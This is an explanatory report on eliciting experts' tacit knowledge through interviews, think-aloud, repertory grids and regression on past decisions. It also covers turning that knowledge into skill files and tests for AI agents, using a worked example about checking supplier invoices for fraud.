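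In a simulation interview, the interviewer gives the expert a realistic scenario, which can be as simple as a page of text. The expert works through it and then lists the main events and decisions. For each event, the interviewer asks what the expert thought was going on, which cues mattered, what they would do and what mistakes a less experienced person might make. This method suits office work well because a real draft or a folder of last month's files can serve as the scenario.

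Militello tested the methods on 23 graduate students who had never done this kind of interview. After a six-hour workshop, they interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject experts and psychologists then reviewed the material without knowing how each student had been told to interview. They judged it accurate, relevant and mostly about thinking rather than physical actions. So beginners can collect useful knowledge this way, but the study did not show that these methods work better than an ordinary conversation with a good interviewer.

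### Thinking aloud and watching recordings

Interviews about the past depend on memory. An expert can instead say what she is thinking while she works. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the conditions under which such reports are trustworthy. The expert should voice the thoughts already passing through her mind, without explaining or justifying them. Those thoughts should be in words or easy to put into words, and she should report them during the task, or immediately after a short one, before she forgets them. The report will omit anything that never reaches her conscious attention.

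Unlike thinking aloud, explaining makes people think about things they would otherwise have ignored. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's performance, while having to explain themselves improved it. An expert who explains as she works may therefore be describing a more careful version of her normal work. The surgeons who taught colonoscopy had to think aloud, but they were also explaining the procedure to a student, so their omissions are not a fair test of thinking aloud under Ericsson and Simon's rules.

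Thinking aloud is impractical for someone who is leading a resuscitation or talking to a customer, but a recording can help them recall their thinking afterward. In *Getting inside the expert head* (2018), four trauma team leaders wore eye-tracking glasses during ten real resuscitations, then watched the first-person video and explained what they had been thinking. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* showed clips of coronary bypass operations to nine experts and collected 137 items from them, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. For work at a computer, a screen recording would serve the same purpose. It also shows what the expert did, including checks so automatic that she would never mention them.

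### Comparing examples and mapping concepts

An expert who can't define what she is looking for can often say how two examples differ. The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s, uses this ability. The interviewer presents three examples and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The expert then rates every example on a scale based on her answer, and the interviewer repeats the process with another three.

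Suppose an accountant compares her firm's suppliers and comes up with the first two scales below. The interviewer adds a third, about how closely she checks each supplier's invoices.

| Scale from 1 to 5 | Cleaner | Printer | Courier | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reach (1) or hard to reach (5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixed prices (1) or varying prices (5) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Light checking (1) or close checking (5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

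Her checking differs from the first scale by a total of 1 point across the four suppliers, and from the second by 5. She seems to check suppliers more closely when they are hard to reach, which she may never have noticed. Four suppliers are far too few to prove it, but the interviewer can now ask her about this pattern.

A concept map, which Joseph Novak and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, shows how an expert thinks the parts of a subject fit together. The expert writes down the main concepts and draws labelled lines between them, so that each linked pair reads as a short sentence. For example, a line labelled "require" might join "changed bank details" to "a phone call to the supplier". Gaps are easy to see because a concept with no lines needs more explanation.

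The table sets out what each method is good for.

| Method | Brings out | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision method | Cues, goals and turning points in difficult cases | Routine work, and how common each cue is |
| Task diagram | The main steps and which are hard | How to do the hard ones |
| Knowledge audit | Many short examples of skill | How the examples fit into a whole case |
| Simulation interview | How different experts read the same case | Whatever the scenario leaves out |
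| Thinking aloud | The order of conscious steps | Automatic recognition |
| Recordings with commentary | Real actions, and cues in their setting | Rare events that nobody recorded |
| Repertory grid | Distinctions the expert makes without naming them | Steps and timing |
| Concept map | Concepts and the links between them | Skills of perception and movement |

### Which supplier invoices to query

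Suppose an employer wants an agent to check supplier invoices before payment, a job its accountant has done for 12 years. When her manager asks how she decides which invoices to query, she says she picks those that don't match the order or look unusually large.

The manager then asks her to recall a real invoice that she was right to query. She remembers one for $4,850 from the firm that cleans the offices. It matched the order, but she held it and phoned the cleaners, who had never sent it. Someone had copied an earlier invoice and changed the bank details. They build a short timeline: she opened the invoice, compared it with the order, looked at last month's invoice and phoned the cleaners. The manager asks about the moment she went back to last month's invoice.

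| Question | Her answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| What did you notice? | The invoice number was one higher than last month's, although the cleaners have dozens of other customers. | A cue |
| What were you trying to avoid? | Losing the money for good. Paying the cleaners two days late does much less harm. | A reason |
| What would have made you pay it? | If we were their only customer, the numbers would run in order. Our gardener's always do. | An exception |
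| What if the number had looked normal? | I would still have phoned about the new bank details, using the number we had on file. | A second cue and what to do about it |
| What would a trainee have missed? | That it was just under $5,000, the limit above which the director has to approve it. | A third cue |

According to her first answer, she should have paid this invoice, because it matched the order and was not especially large. But its size was suspicious because it was just small enough to avoid a second look.

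The manager also asks the expert about a query that turned out to be wrong. The expert once held a printer's invoice for a week because the bank details had changed. The change was genuine, and the printer delayed the firm's next order. Since then, she has phoned the supplier the same day. The successful case did not reveal this limit on how long to hold an invoice.

The details about the gardener, the director's $5,000 limit and the annoyed printer are local, so no language model will have them unless someone supplies them. The reasons are useful too, because the agent can use them in cases she never mentioned. Someone still has to turn the answers into instructions and test them.

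The manager should check the cues against past invoices before relying on them. Suppose the firm received 3,000 invoices last year, and 40 had consecutive numbers that the exception did not explain. If 4 of those 40 were wrong or fraudulent, compared with 15 of the other 2,960, then an invoice with the cue had a 10% chance of a problem, and one without it had about a 0.5% chance. An invoice with the cue would be well worth a phone call, even though nine in ten of the calls would find nothing wrong.

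### Whether the effort pays off

These methods are slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that trained analysts need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and their own colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide from two surgical societies, allows three to six months for interviews that typically involve more than 15 experts.

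The few studies that have compared the speed of elicitation methods suggest that the choice of method matters. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) compared four techniques and found that analysing people's thinking aloud was less efficient than simpler exercises such as sorting cards into groups. But a quick method is useful only if it uncovers the knowledge that someone needs, and card sorting would probably miss some of it.

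The delegation formula shows roughly when interviews are worth the time. Delegating the bookkeeper's high-stakes report with a 20-minute check took an average of 229 minutes. If 30 hours of interviews raised the share of acceptable reports from 85% to 95%, the average would fall to about 100 minutes, and the time saved would match the time spent on interviews after 14 reports. That would take more than a year for one monthly report, but only a week for a team that produces 14 such reports a week. The ten-point improvement is only an assumption, but the calculation suggests saving long interviews for work that is frequent or has high stakes. A 20-minute task diagram and a few questions about one real case are quick enough to use for almost any task. AI interviewers may also reduce the time people spend on interviews.

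The best evidence that elicitation is worthwhile comes from studies of training people. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) pooled studies that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with other training, and found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations for the former. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with such training would do better than about 81% of those with other training. This is a large effect for teaching, but it came from a fairly small number of studies and varied substantially with the method and setting. It also doesn't carry over directly to AI systems, whose training already covers much of what a human trainee has to learn.

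A project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital shows how interviews can change the content of training. Militello and a team of clinicians wanted to help doctors recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They conducted 14 critical decision interviews, which produced 23 incidents, and used these to build six simulated cases. Cold hands and feet had emerged from the interviews as an important cue, so the team packed the mannequin's hands and feet in ice. In the incidents, sepsis also developed slowly, whereas existing simulations usually started when the patient was already very ill.

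The hospital still runs the training, and its teachers believe it has made doctors better at recognising sepsis. The measured results can't show whether it has, because they come from a test of whether the cases could distinguish experts from novices. The 18 doctors who tried the cases recognised sepsis in only 19 of 54 attempts. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 0.5 to 13.8, which is compatible with no difference.

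### When accounts are invented or conflict

A serious objection to all interview methods is that experts may make up their explanations afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed how easily people do this. Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers can't expect people to explain their decisions accurately, so they draw inferences from the interviews. It helps to ask "What did you see next?" instead of "Why did you do that?", because experts can answer the first question from memory without coming up with a theory.

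An expert who knows how an incident ended may remember warning signs that she did not notice at the time. According to Militello, people in one study described the same incident in the same way three and five months after the first interview, but an invented story can be just as stable as a true one. The best protection is to check her account against records made at the time, such as emails, drafts or a patient's chart. An employer can also give the expert new cases whose outcomes she does not know and see whether she uses the cues she described.

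Experts may also disagree, though some apparent disagreements are only omissions. Even after prompting, the cricothyrotomy experts each described about two-thirds of the steps. If experts omitted steps independently, two would together describe about 88% of the steps and three about 96%. Experts probably overlook many of the same steps, so the real figures will be lower. Sullivan and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that two to five experts are enough.

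Asking experts to comment on each other's accounts will show which differences are real. A project described on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's website combined critical decision interviews with the Delphi technique, in which a panel answers questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. The researchers used the interviews to find cues for sepsis and the panel to agree on what nursing students should learn. Consensus is useful for writing a syllabus, but the majority can be wrong. If two accountants disagree about whether consecutive invoice numbers matter, checking last year's invoices is more reliable than taking a vote. If they disagree about how long a small supplier should wait to be paid, they may have different priorities, and their employer has to choose.

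In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues interviewed 102 anaesthesiologists after simulated emergencies and found it hard to keep the technique consistent across a large team of interviewers. An organisation that wants to compare its experts' answers should therefore use the same cases and core questions for everyone.

### What happened to expert systems

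In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to put experts' knowledge into machines on a large scale. They built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing what they said as if–then rules. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the pioneers, saw that the bottleneck was getting the knowledge out of people, which was expensive and often done with improvised methods. A pessimist could reasonably expect attempts to write down expertise for AI agents to stall in the same way.

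Eliciting expertise was only part of the difficulty of building an expert system. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (Leu and Abbass, 2018) describes three stages that most accounts of knowledge acquisition share: collecting information from the expert, analysing it and representing the result. For an expert system, the third stage meant turning everything into executable rules, and the system could not handle a case that no rule fitted. A language model can use the accountant's answers in ordinary English, which removes much of that work.

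It does not make the accountant better at saying what she knows, or keep her answers up to date. Keeping knowledge up to date was another heavy burden for expert systems. XCON, which Digital Equipment used to configure its computers, was one of the most successful. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that roughly half of them changed every year. The accountant's knowledge will change too. If the gardener takes on a few more customers, consecutive numbers on his invoices will no longer be normal, but the agent will keep accepting them until someone tells it.

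## Using AI to extract expertise from interviews and past decisions

Writing down expertise takes interviewers and analysts a lot of time, and a language model can do part of their work. It can interview the expert, or it can study the expert's past decisions and infer rules that would lead to them. An employer who wants the accountant's knowledge of invoices could have a chatbot ask her about cases she remembers, or give a model last year's 3,000 invoices and a record of which ones she queried.

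An interview can only capture what she is able to say. The records might show something she never thought to mention, such as that she holds invoices numbered just after the previous one. But inference is limited to what the records contain, and they would not show that she phones suppliers the same day because a long delay once annoyed the printer.

### AI systems as interviewers

In *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, Roudiere and Lento (2026) tested an AI interviewer at a consulting firm whose staff must report on their projects every three months. After a year, the firm had received only a quarter of the 1,200 reports it expected. The interviewer consists of three agents. One asks questions, another writes up the answers, and a third scores the draft from 0 to 5 on each of the firm's requirements and suggests what to ask next. The interview moves to the next section when every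 requirement scores at least 4.

Twelve employees took 94 minutes on average to finish a report this way, compared with the four to five hours that the firm says it used to take. The new reports scored 6.84 out of 10 for quality, while older reports that a senior employee had rated as high quality averaged 6.47. But the same small model, Gemma 3 27B, asked the questions, wrote the reports, decided when they were complete and gave the scores. Its scores for older reports did rise with the senior employee's ratings, so they are somewhat informative, but nobody tested whether colleagues learned more from the new reports.

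The interviewer also repeated itself because it always pursued the first requirement the draft had not met, even if the employee had nothing to add. Seven of the twelve employees locked the section about their own tasks to make the interviewer move on. It sometimes invented content too, so employees had to proofread the result. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes a newer workplace interviewer that checks whether each new question means the same as an earlier one, which should help with the repetition but not with the invented content. Roudiere and Lento cite a 2025 study by Kuks and colleagues in which experts liked talking to a chatbot, but its summaries omitted information and occasionally included invented details.

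Researchers often simulate interviews because they need to know what there was to find before they can measure how much an interviewer recovers. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested a GPT-4o chatbot that asks people what a new piece of software should do. About half of its questions depended strongly on earlier answers. Roudiere and Lento report that in 33 simulated interviews, the better version of the chatbot recovered about 70% of the intended requirements and made mistakes about as often as trained human interviewers. Its weaknesses included overly broad questions and trouble staying coherent in long conversations.

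*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure. An agent questioned employees, simulated by language models, to work out what the columns of a company data table meant, and it recovered everything in 94.9% of 864 runs. It could follow referrals from one employee to the next and often didn't need to reach the one specialist who knew the whole table. The result is good evidence that an agent can find out who knows what in a large organisation. But each fact was already in words before the agent asked for it, so the result provides almost no evidence on whether the agent can help a person put something into words for the first time.

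Few studies directly compare AI interviewers with human ones. In one part of *MimiTalk* (2025), ten researchers conducted both human and AI interviews, and analysts compared the results without knowing which were which. The AI interviews produced more technical insights and franker views on sensitive topics, while the human ones were better on cultural matters. *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* found AI interviews faster and better structured than human ones, but ChatGPT took the place of the expert, so the method saved the expert's time without drawing on her knowledge.

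### Whether follow-up questions help

Good human interviewers get much of their material from follow-up questions, but it is unclear how well models ask them. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, found conflicting evidence on the quality of their follow-ups.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, ran a stricter test. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten main questions and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then chose what they would do in 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices from the transcripts. It was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 40.7%. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, GPT-5 was right 40.2%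 of the time with the tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The dilemmas concerned personal values, so the result doesn't carry over directly to skilled work, where some answers are better than others, but the reason for the failure probably does. For 85% of the wrong predictions, a second model that checked the transcripts found nothing in them that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. People had described themselves in general terms. If an accountant tells a chatbot only that she is "careful with new suppliers", an agent can't use that answer to decide which invoice to hold.

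Su and colleagues suggest asking about past behaviour in short scenarios that closely resemble the decisions of interest, much as the critical decision method asks about real incidents. Their fixed questions already did this to some extent, for example by asking about a rule and a time the person had broken it, but did not help. So an AI interviewer probably needs real cases from the job, such as last month's invoices, rather than a better list of general questions. Using real cases would also make it less likely to lead the expert. If a chatbot asks "Do you query unusually large invoices?", the expert may simply repeat the chatbot's textbook theory.

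### When a model of the expert beats the expert

Researchers inferred experts' rules from their decisions long before language models existed. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used personality-test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weights on the 11 test scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' true diagnoses. He then rated the patients again using only the weights.

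For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model's ratings matched the true diagnoses better than the psychologist's own. The typical improvement was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

A model of a psychologist's ratings can be more accurate than the psychologist, without any new information, because the psychologist is inconsistent. Simple rules outperform clinicians partly for the same reason. Tiredness, boredom and distraction add random changes that make the psychologist's ratings less accurate. The regression averages over these changes and recovers the psychologist's usual policy, which the model then applies the same way every time.

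The model also loses something, because a psychologist may notice a meaningful combination of scores that simple weights can't express. Goldberg used a formula that shows both effects:

model's accuracy = G × E

psychologist's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E, the accuracy of the best possible weights, averaged 0.46. G, how closely the model's ratings agree with ratings from those weights, averaged 0.68. S, how closely the psychologist followed the model, averaged 0.77. C, how well the psychologist's departures from the model matched whatever the best weights missed, averaged 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore G × E = 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The psychologists lost about 0.07 of this by departing from their own weights, and the insight in those departures recovered only about 0.05.

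Kahneman and Klein consider inconsistency the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. They cite a review by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) that found the same effect across many studies of judgment.

Removing inconsistency does not correct systematic errors. These errors lower G in the formula, which is why the models reached only 0.31 when the best weights would have reached 0.46. If the accountant distrusts foreign suppliers for no good reason, that bias may not affect her decisions on a busy day, but a model of her will apply it to every invoice.

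Averaging the ratings of several experts also reduces random error, and it can cancel out some of their individual biases. The average of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, better than the typical model, and modelling that average did not improve the result further. But averaging requires every expert to judge every case.

### Inferring decision steps from tutoring conversations

Goldberg's method needs cases described in numbers, but a language model can look for patterns in text and state them in ordinary English. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in maths tutoring.

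Their material was 700 excerpts from online tutoring of children in first to fifth grade, collected by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) for *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and comes with two replies, one from a novice tutor and a better one from an experienced teacher. In one excerpt, a child is asked how many cookies Mike has left after eating three of his four, and answers ten. The novice tutor praised the attempt and awarded a point, while the experienced teacher suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

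Wang and colleagues had also worked with four experienced teachers to develop a framework for such replies. The teachers rewrote novices' replies and discussed each week what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The framework has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a menu of options, so a teacher might choose "careless", "provide a hint" and "correct the mistake".

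Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own version of the experts' decision steps under three conditions. In the first, it had no conversations. In the other two, it read 320 conversations, including the novices' and experts' replies, and had to write exactly three steps in one condition but could write any number in the other. GPT-4o then used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring each replied to five mistakes, with one kind of guidance or none. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10.

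| Guidance | GPT-4o's score, compared with no guidance | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | +0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps written without conversations | +0.43 | 0.48 |
| Three steps from conversations | +0.62 | 0.46 |
| Any number of steps from conversations | +0.72 | −0.09 |
| Experts' own replies | +0.04 | 0 |

The first column of scores averages usefulness, caring and how human the reply sounded, and the second averages only usefulness and caring. Steps from conversations, with no limit on their number, scored higher than the interview framework by 0.25 points when GPT-4o used them and by 0.52 when novices did. Neither of the other two sets of steps differed reliably from the framework. Novices with the best guidance scored about the same as the experts, but the margin of error runs from 0.61 points below the experts to 0.78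 above.

### Whether the model explained the experts

The title of the paper by Cho and colleagues claims much more than that some instructions scored better than others, and the scoring is one reason to doubt that claim. GPT-4o wrote the steps, wrote many of the replies and graded them all, and it rated the experts' replies barely higher than its own unguided ones. In earlier work by Wang and colleagues, human teachers compared replies with the original novice's on a scale from −2 to 2, giving the experts' replies an average preference of 1.26 and unguided GPT-4's replies 0.54. The two results can both be right, because GPT-4o is a later model and Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness to penalise giving away the answer. But together they make it hard to accept that the guided replies were really better than the experts'.

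Cho and colleagues checked the scores against those of a different company's model, Grok 4 Fast, which gave similar results, and had eight experienced tutors rate 40 of the replies. The tutors' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. The scores are therefore less trustworthy for usefulness, which matters most for learning, than for caring, and nobody measured whether any child learned more.

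Most of the improvement was in tone. Novices with the best steps scored 0.82 points higher for caring than those with the interview framework, but the difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. Tone improved because the steps from conversations have the tutor begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the interview framework lists encouragement as one option among many. Starting with something kind is good advice for a novice, but it is hardly tacit knowledge, since the four teachers would probably have mentioned it if asked how to begin a reply.

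The interview framework was also at a disadvantage because its authors meant experts to fill it in for each case. When experts did, the preference for GPT-4's replies rose from 0.54 to 0.95, but when someone filled in the framework at random, the preference fell to 0.32. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the novices the blank menus, so their comparison shows that a list of instructions helps more than a blank form. It covers one framework from four teachers, so it can't show that interviews in general are worse than inference.

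Two further tests bear on whether GPT-4o learned anything from the experts. In one, Cho and colleagues replaced its steps with general tutoring tips from two university websites, and the overall scores were about as good. But the steps from conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness than the two sets of tips, which is the best evidence that GPT-4o drew something about teaching maths from the conversations. The other test repeated the first experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For both models, steps written with and without conversations did not differ reliably. The training of these newer models may already cover school maths well enough that 320 examples add little. An employer's own records should be more valuable, since no model has been trained on them.

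Even steps that work well may not be the ones the experts used. Goldberg calls his regressions "paramorphic" models, which can predict a judgment without describing the thinking behind it. Cho and colleagues argue that GPT-4o learned real decision patterns, on the grounds that its guidance was unreliable after one to three conversations and improved with more. But more examples would also help a model that was only copying the experts' style. A direct test would check whether the steps predict which strategy an expert chooses for a new mistake. The distinction matters much more to an employer who wants to preserve a retiring expert's judgment than to one who only wants better replies.

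### Choosing between interviews and past decisions

Past decisions are most useful when there are many similar ones and the records include what the expert saw at the time. Goldberg modeled the judgments of 29 psychologists, and for one group of 200 patients, every model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. When he fitted the models to only 33 of those patients and tested them on the others, 62% of the models still did better than their psychologists. An accountant who handles 3,000 invoices a year leaves far more to learn from than a director who chooses one new supplier a year.

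If the records show how the decisions turned out, it is usually better to fit a rule to those outcomes than to the expert's opinions, because this avoids copying her systematic errors. In Goldberg's data, a simple formula based on real diagnoses reached 0.44, higher than any of the 29 models. Learning from an expert's decisions is most valuable when outcomes are missing or arrive years later, but then no one can tell which of her habits are mistakes.

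An interview is the better choice when the relevant information never reached the records, such as what a supplier said on the phone, or when conditions have changed since the expert made the decisions. It is also better for learning what the expert is trying to achieve. A record of held invoices shows what the accountant did, but an agent facing an unfamiliar case needs to know that she would rather pay two days late than lose the money.

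Experts may prefer one method for their own reasons. *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) reports that operators worried about surveillance and about the extra work of contributing what they knew. Analysing an expert's past decisions takes almost none of her time, but it may feel much more like being watched than an interview would, because in an interview she can decide what to say.

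The two methods can also correct each other. An employer could have a model infer rules from the accountant's past decisions, then interview her about the invoices where she departed from them. Goldberg's formula suggests that such departures are a mixture of random inconsistency and real insight, which the records alone can't separate. If she explains that the invoice numbers ran in sequence, the employer has found a cue that the rules missed. If she can't see now why she held the invoice, she may just have been inconsistent. None of these studies tested this combination, but it would focus the interview on the cases where she has most to add.

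Neither the rules nor her departures from them will cover events that are missing from the records. If a type of fraud affects one invoice in 1,000, a sample of 320 invoices has a 73% chance of containing no examples of it. A model that learns from a sample with no examples will treat the next fraudulent invoice as an ordinary one, without warning. An interviewer can ask the accountant about such events, since she may remember a case from ten years ago or have heard of one at another firm. Her advice about them deserves some caution, because she has had little chance to find out whether it works.

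## Writing expertise as instructions, examples and tests for AI

Someone still has to turn interviews and past decisions into written instructions that an agent can follow. To check invoices as the accountant does, an agent needs to know what to look for, when an exception applies and when to stop and ask her.

### What each form of instruction conveys

| Form | Example for invoices | What it adds |
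|---|---|---|
| Rule | Hold any invoice with new bank details | What to do in a case someone foresaw |
| Reason | Money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back | How to decide when no rule fits |
| Worked example | The cleaners' invoice, with the right decision | How several signs combine in one case |
| Acceptance criteria | Every invoice has a decision, and every hold has a reason | When the work is finished |
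| Scoring rubric | Three points for naming the right warning sign | How good the work is |
| Hand-back condition | Send held invoices to the accountant the same day | Where the agent's authority ends |

Suppose a supplier asks the firm to pay half of an invoice into a second account. None of the accountant's rules covers this, but an agent given her reasons for worrying about bank details can work out that it should hold the payment. She still needs rules to keep the common cases consistent, because a model given only reasons might assess the same risk differently from one run to the next.

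A scoring rubric is a list of criteria with a weight for each. The score is Σwₖsₖ / Σwₖ, where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the work meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. A rubric for the agent's notes to the accountant might give 3 points for naming the right warning sign, 2 for including the supplier's phone number and 1 for keeping to one sentence. A one-sentence note with the right sign but no phone number would score 4 out of 6, or 67%. Under acceptance criteria that required the phone number, the same note would fail.

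Writers easily forget to specify when the agent should stop. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a reusable skill as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a stopping condition, and an interface for a person or program to call it. Without the stopping condition, whoever called the skill can't tell when to take over again. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of instruction files on the code-sharing site GitHub, suggests that many describe a procedure but not how to check the result or handle a failure.

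### The accountant's knowledge on one page

The accountant's answers from the interview fit into a short text:

> **Checking supplier invoices before payment.** Mark each invoice "pay" or "hold" and give a one-sentence reason. If in doubt, hold, because money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back, while paying a real supplier two days late does little harm. Hold an invoice if it does not match the order or if the bank details differ from the ones on file. Also hold it if its number is one higher than the same supplier's last invoice, which suggests that someone copied the old one. The gardener is an exception to this numbering rule because he has no other customers. Hold any invoice with a total just under $5,000 too, since the director has to approve anything above that and a fraudster may aim below it. For example, hold a $4,850 invoice from the office cleaners that matches the order but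 has new bank details and a number one higher than last month's. Pay a $310 invoice from the gardener that matches the order and the bank details on file, even though its number is one higher than last month's. Send held invoices to the accountant the same day, with the supplier's phone number from our records, never from the invoice. Do not change bank details yourself.

Both examples involve consecutive invoice numbers, so an agent can't get them right by treating consecutive numbers as proof of fraud. Two unrelated examples would be less useful because they'd differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The deadline for sending held invoices comes from the case of the printer who delayed an order after waiting a week for payment.

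### Skill files and how an agent loads them

The manager can save this text as a skill file so that he doesn't have to paste it into every request. A skill file is a reusable package of instructions, examples and sometimes code that an agent loads for a class of tasks. Anthropic introduced the format, "Agent Skills", in October 2025, and other companies' agents now use it too. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description. The folder can also hold programs, templates and reference documents.

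The agent loads a skill in stages. According to Anthropic, the software shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill at startup. If the model judges a skill relevant to its task, it reads the full SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only if it needs them. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives sizes of about 50 tokens for the name and description, 500 for the full SKILL.md and 2,000 or more for reference files. An agent with 100 skills would therefore start with about 5,000 tokens of descriptions instead of 50,000 tokens of instructions. In a sample of about 767,000 public skills, the median SKILL.md was longer than Anthropic's figure, at roughly 1,200 tokens, and 60% of the skills had no other file.

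The model sees only a skill's description at first, so it may never read the instructions if the description is vague. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that people who adopt a skill often address this problem by listing the exact situations in which an agent should use it. For example, "Use when checking a supplier's invoice before payment, not for invoices we send to customers" is a much better description than "Helps with invoices".

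In *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), David Boram Hong collected recommended practices from 29 sources and found that more than 99% of the public SKILL.md files he checked violated at least one. A standard that almost every file fails may be too strict to separate good files from bad ones. Malicious files from strangers are a more serious problem. Jiang, Li and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one marketplace to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

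### Testing the instructions on past invoices

The manager has already used last year's invoices to check the accountant's cues, so he needs different ones to test the instructions. Suppose he takes 120 from the year before: 40 that she queried and 80 chosen at random from those she paid. He removes her notes and anything that happened after she made her decision, because details such as the phone call to the cleaners would reveal the fraud to the agent. He then sets half of the invoices aside.

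The agent checks each invoice in the other half five times with the skill file and five times without it. The runs without the file show whether the agent does just as well on its own. The table shows invented but plausible results.

| | Held, out of 100 runs on invoices she queried | Held, out of 200 runs on invoices she paid |
|---|---|---|
| No skill file | 46 | 14 |
| First version | 81 | 38 |

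With the file, the agent catches far more of what the accountant would catch, but it also holds 19% of the invoices she paid. At 3,000 invoices a year, that would mean more than 500 unnecessary phone calls. The manager and the accountant go through the disagreements together.

| What the agent did | Why | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| Held the window cleaner's invoices in all five runs | He has only one other customer, so his numbers often run in order | Add him to the exception |
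| Held the $4,900 rent invoice in three runs of five | "Just under $5,000" doesn't allow for regular bills | Add "unless this supplier always charges about that much" |
| Held ordinary invoices with a spelling mistake in one or two runs | "If in doubt, hold" is too broad | Limit it to doubts about who will receive the money |
| Held an invoice she had paid, in all five runs | It was a duplicate that she had missed | Correct the answer and keep the instruction |

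When the agent differs from the expert in every run, the instructions probably lack a fact or contain a wrong one. When it differs only in some runs, the wording is probably ambiguous. Someone should look at each disagreement instead of assuming that the expert is right. With the duplicate, that assumption would lead the manager to rewrite a good instruction to reproduce her mistake.

After the changes, the manager tests the new version on the half of the invoices he set aside. Retesting on the same invoices would mainly show him that he had fixed the cases he already knew about. Suppose the agent now holds 88 out of 100 in the first column and 12 out of 200 in the second. The second rate means about 180 unnecessary calls a year, or three or four a week. The 88% is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 20 different invoices and five runs on the same invoice tend to agree.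 The true rate could be below 70%.

### How much skill files help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on 87 difficult tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. People prepared the files, which had to contain expertise for a whole class of problems, not the answer to the task. The study tested 18 configurations, each combining a model with the software that runs it as an agent. Every configuration attempted every task three times with the files and three times without, and a program checked whether each result was right.

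With the files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

| Field | Gain in points | Without files | With files | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
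| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

The skill files helped most where a task depended on a specialised procedure that rarely appears in training data. One task was to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill file, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the file, which named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to compute it.

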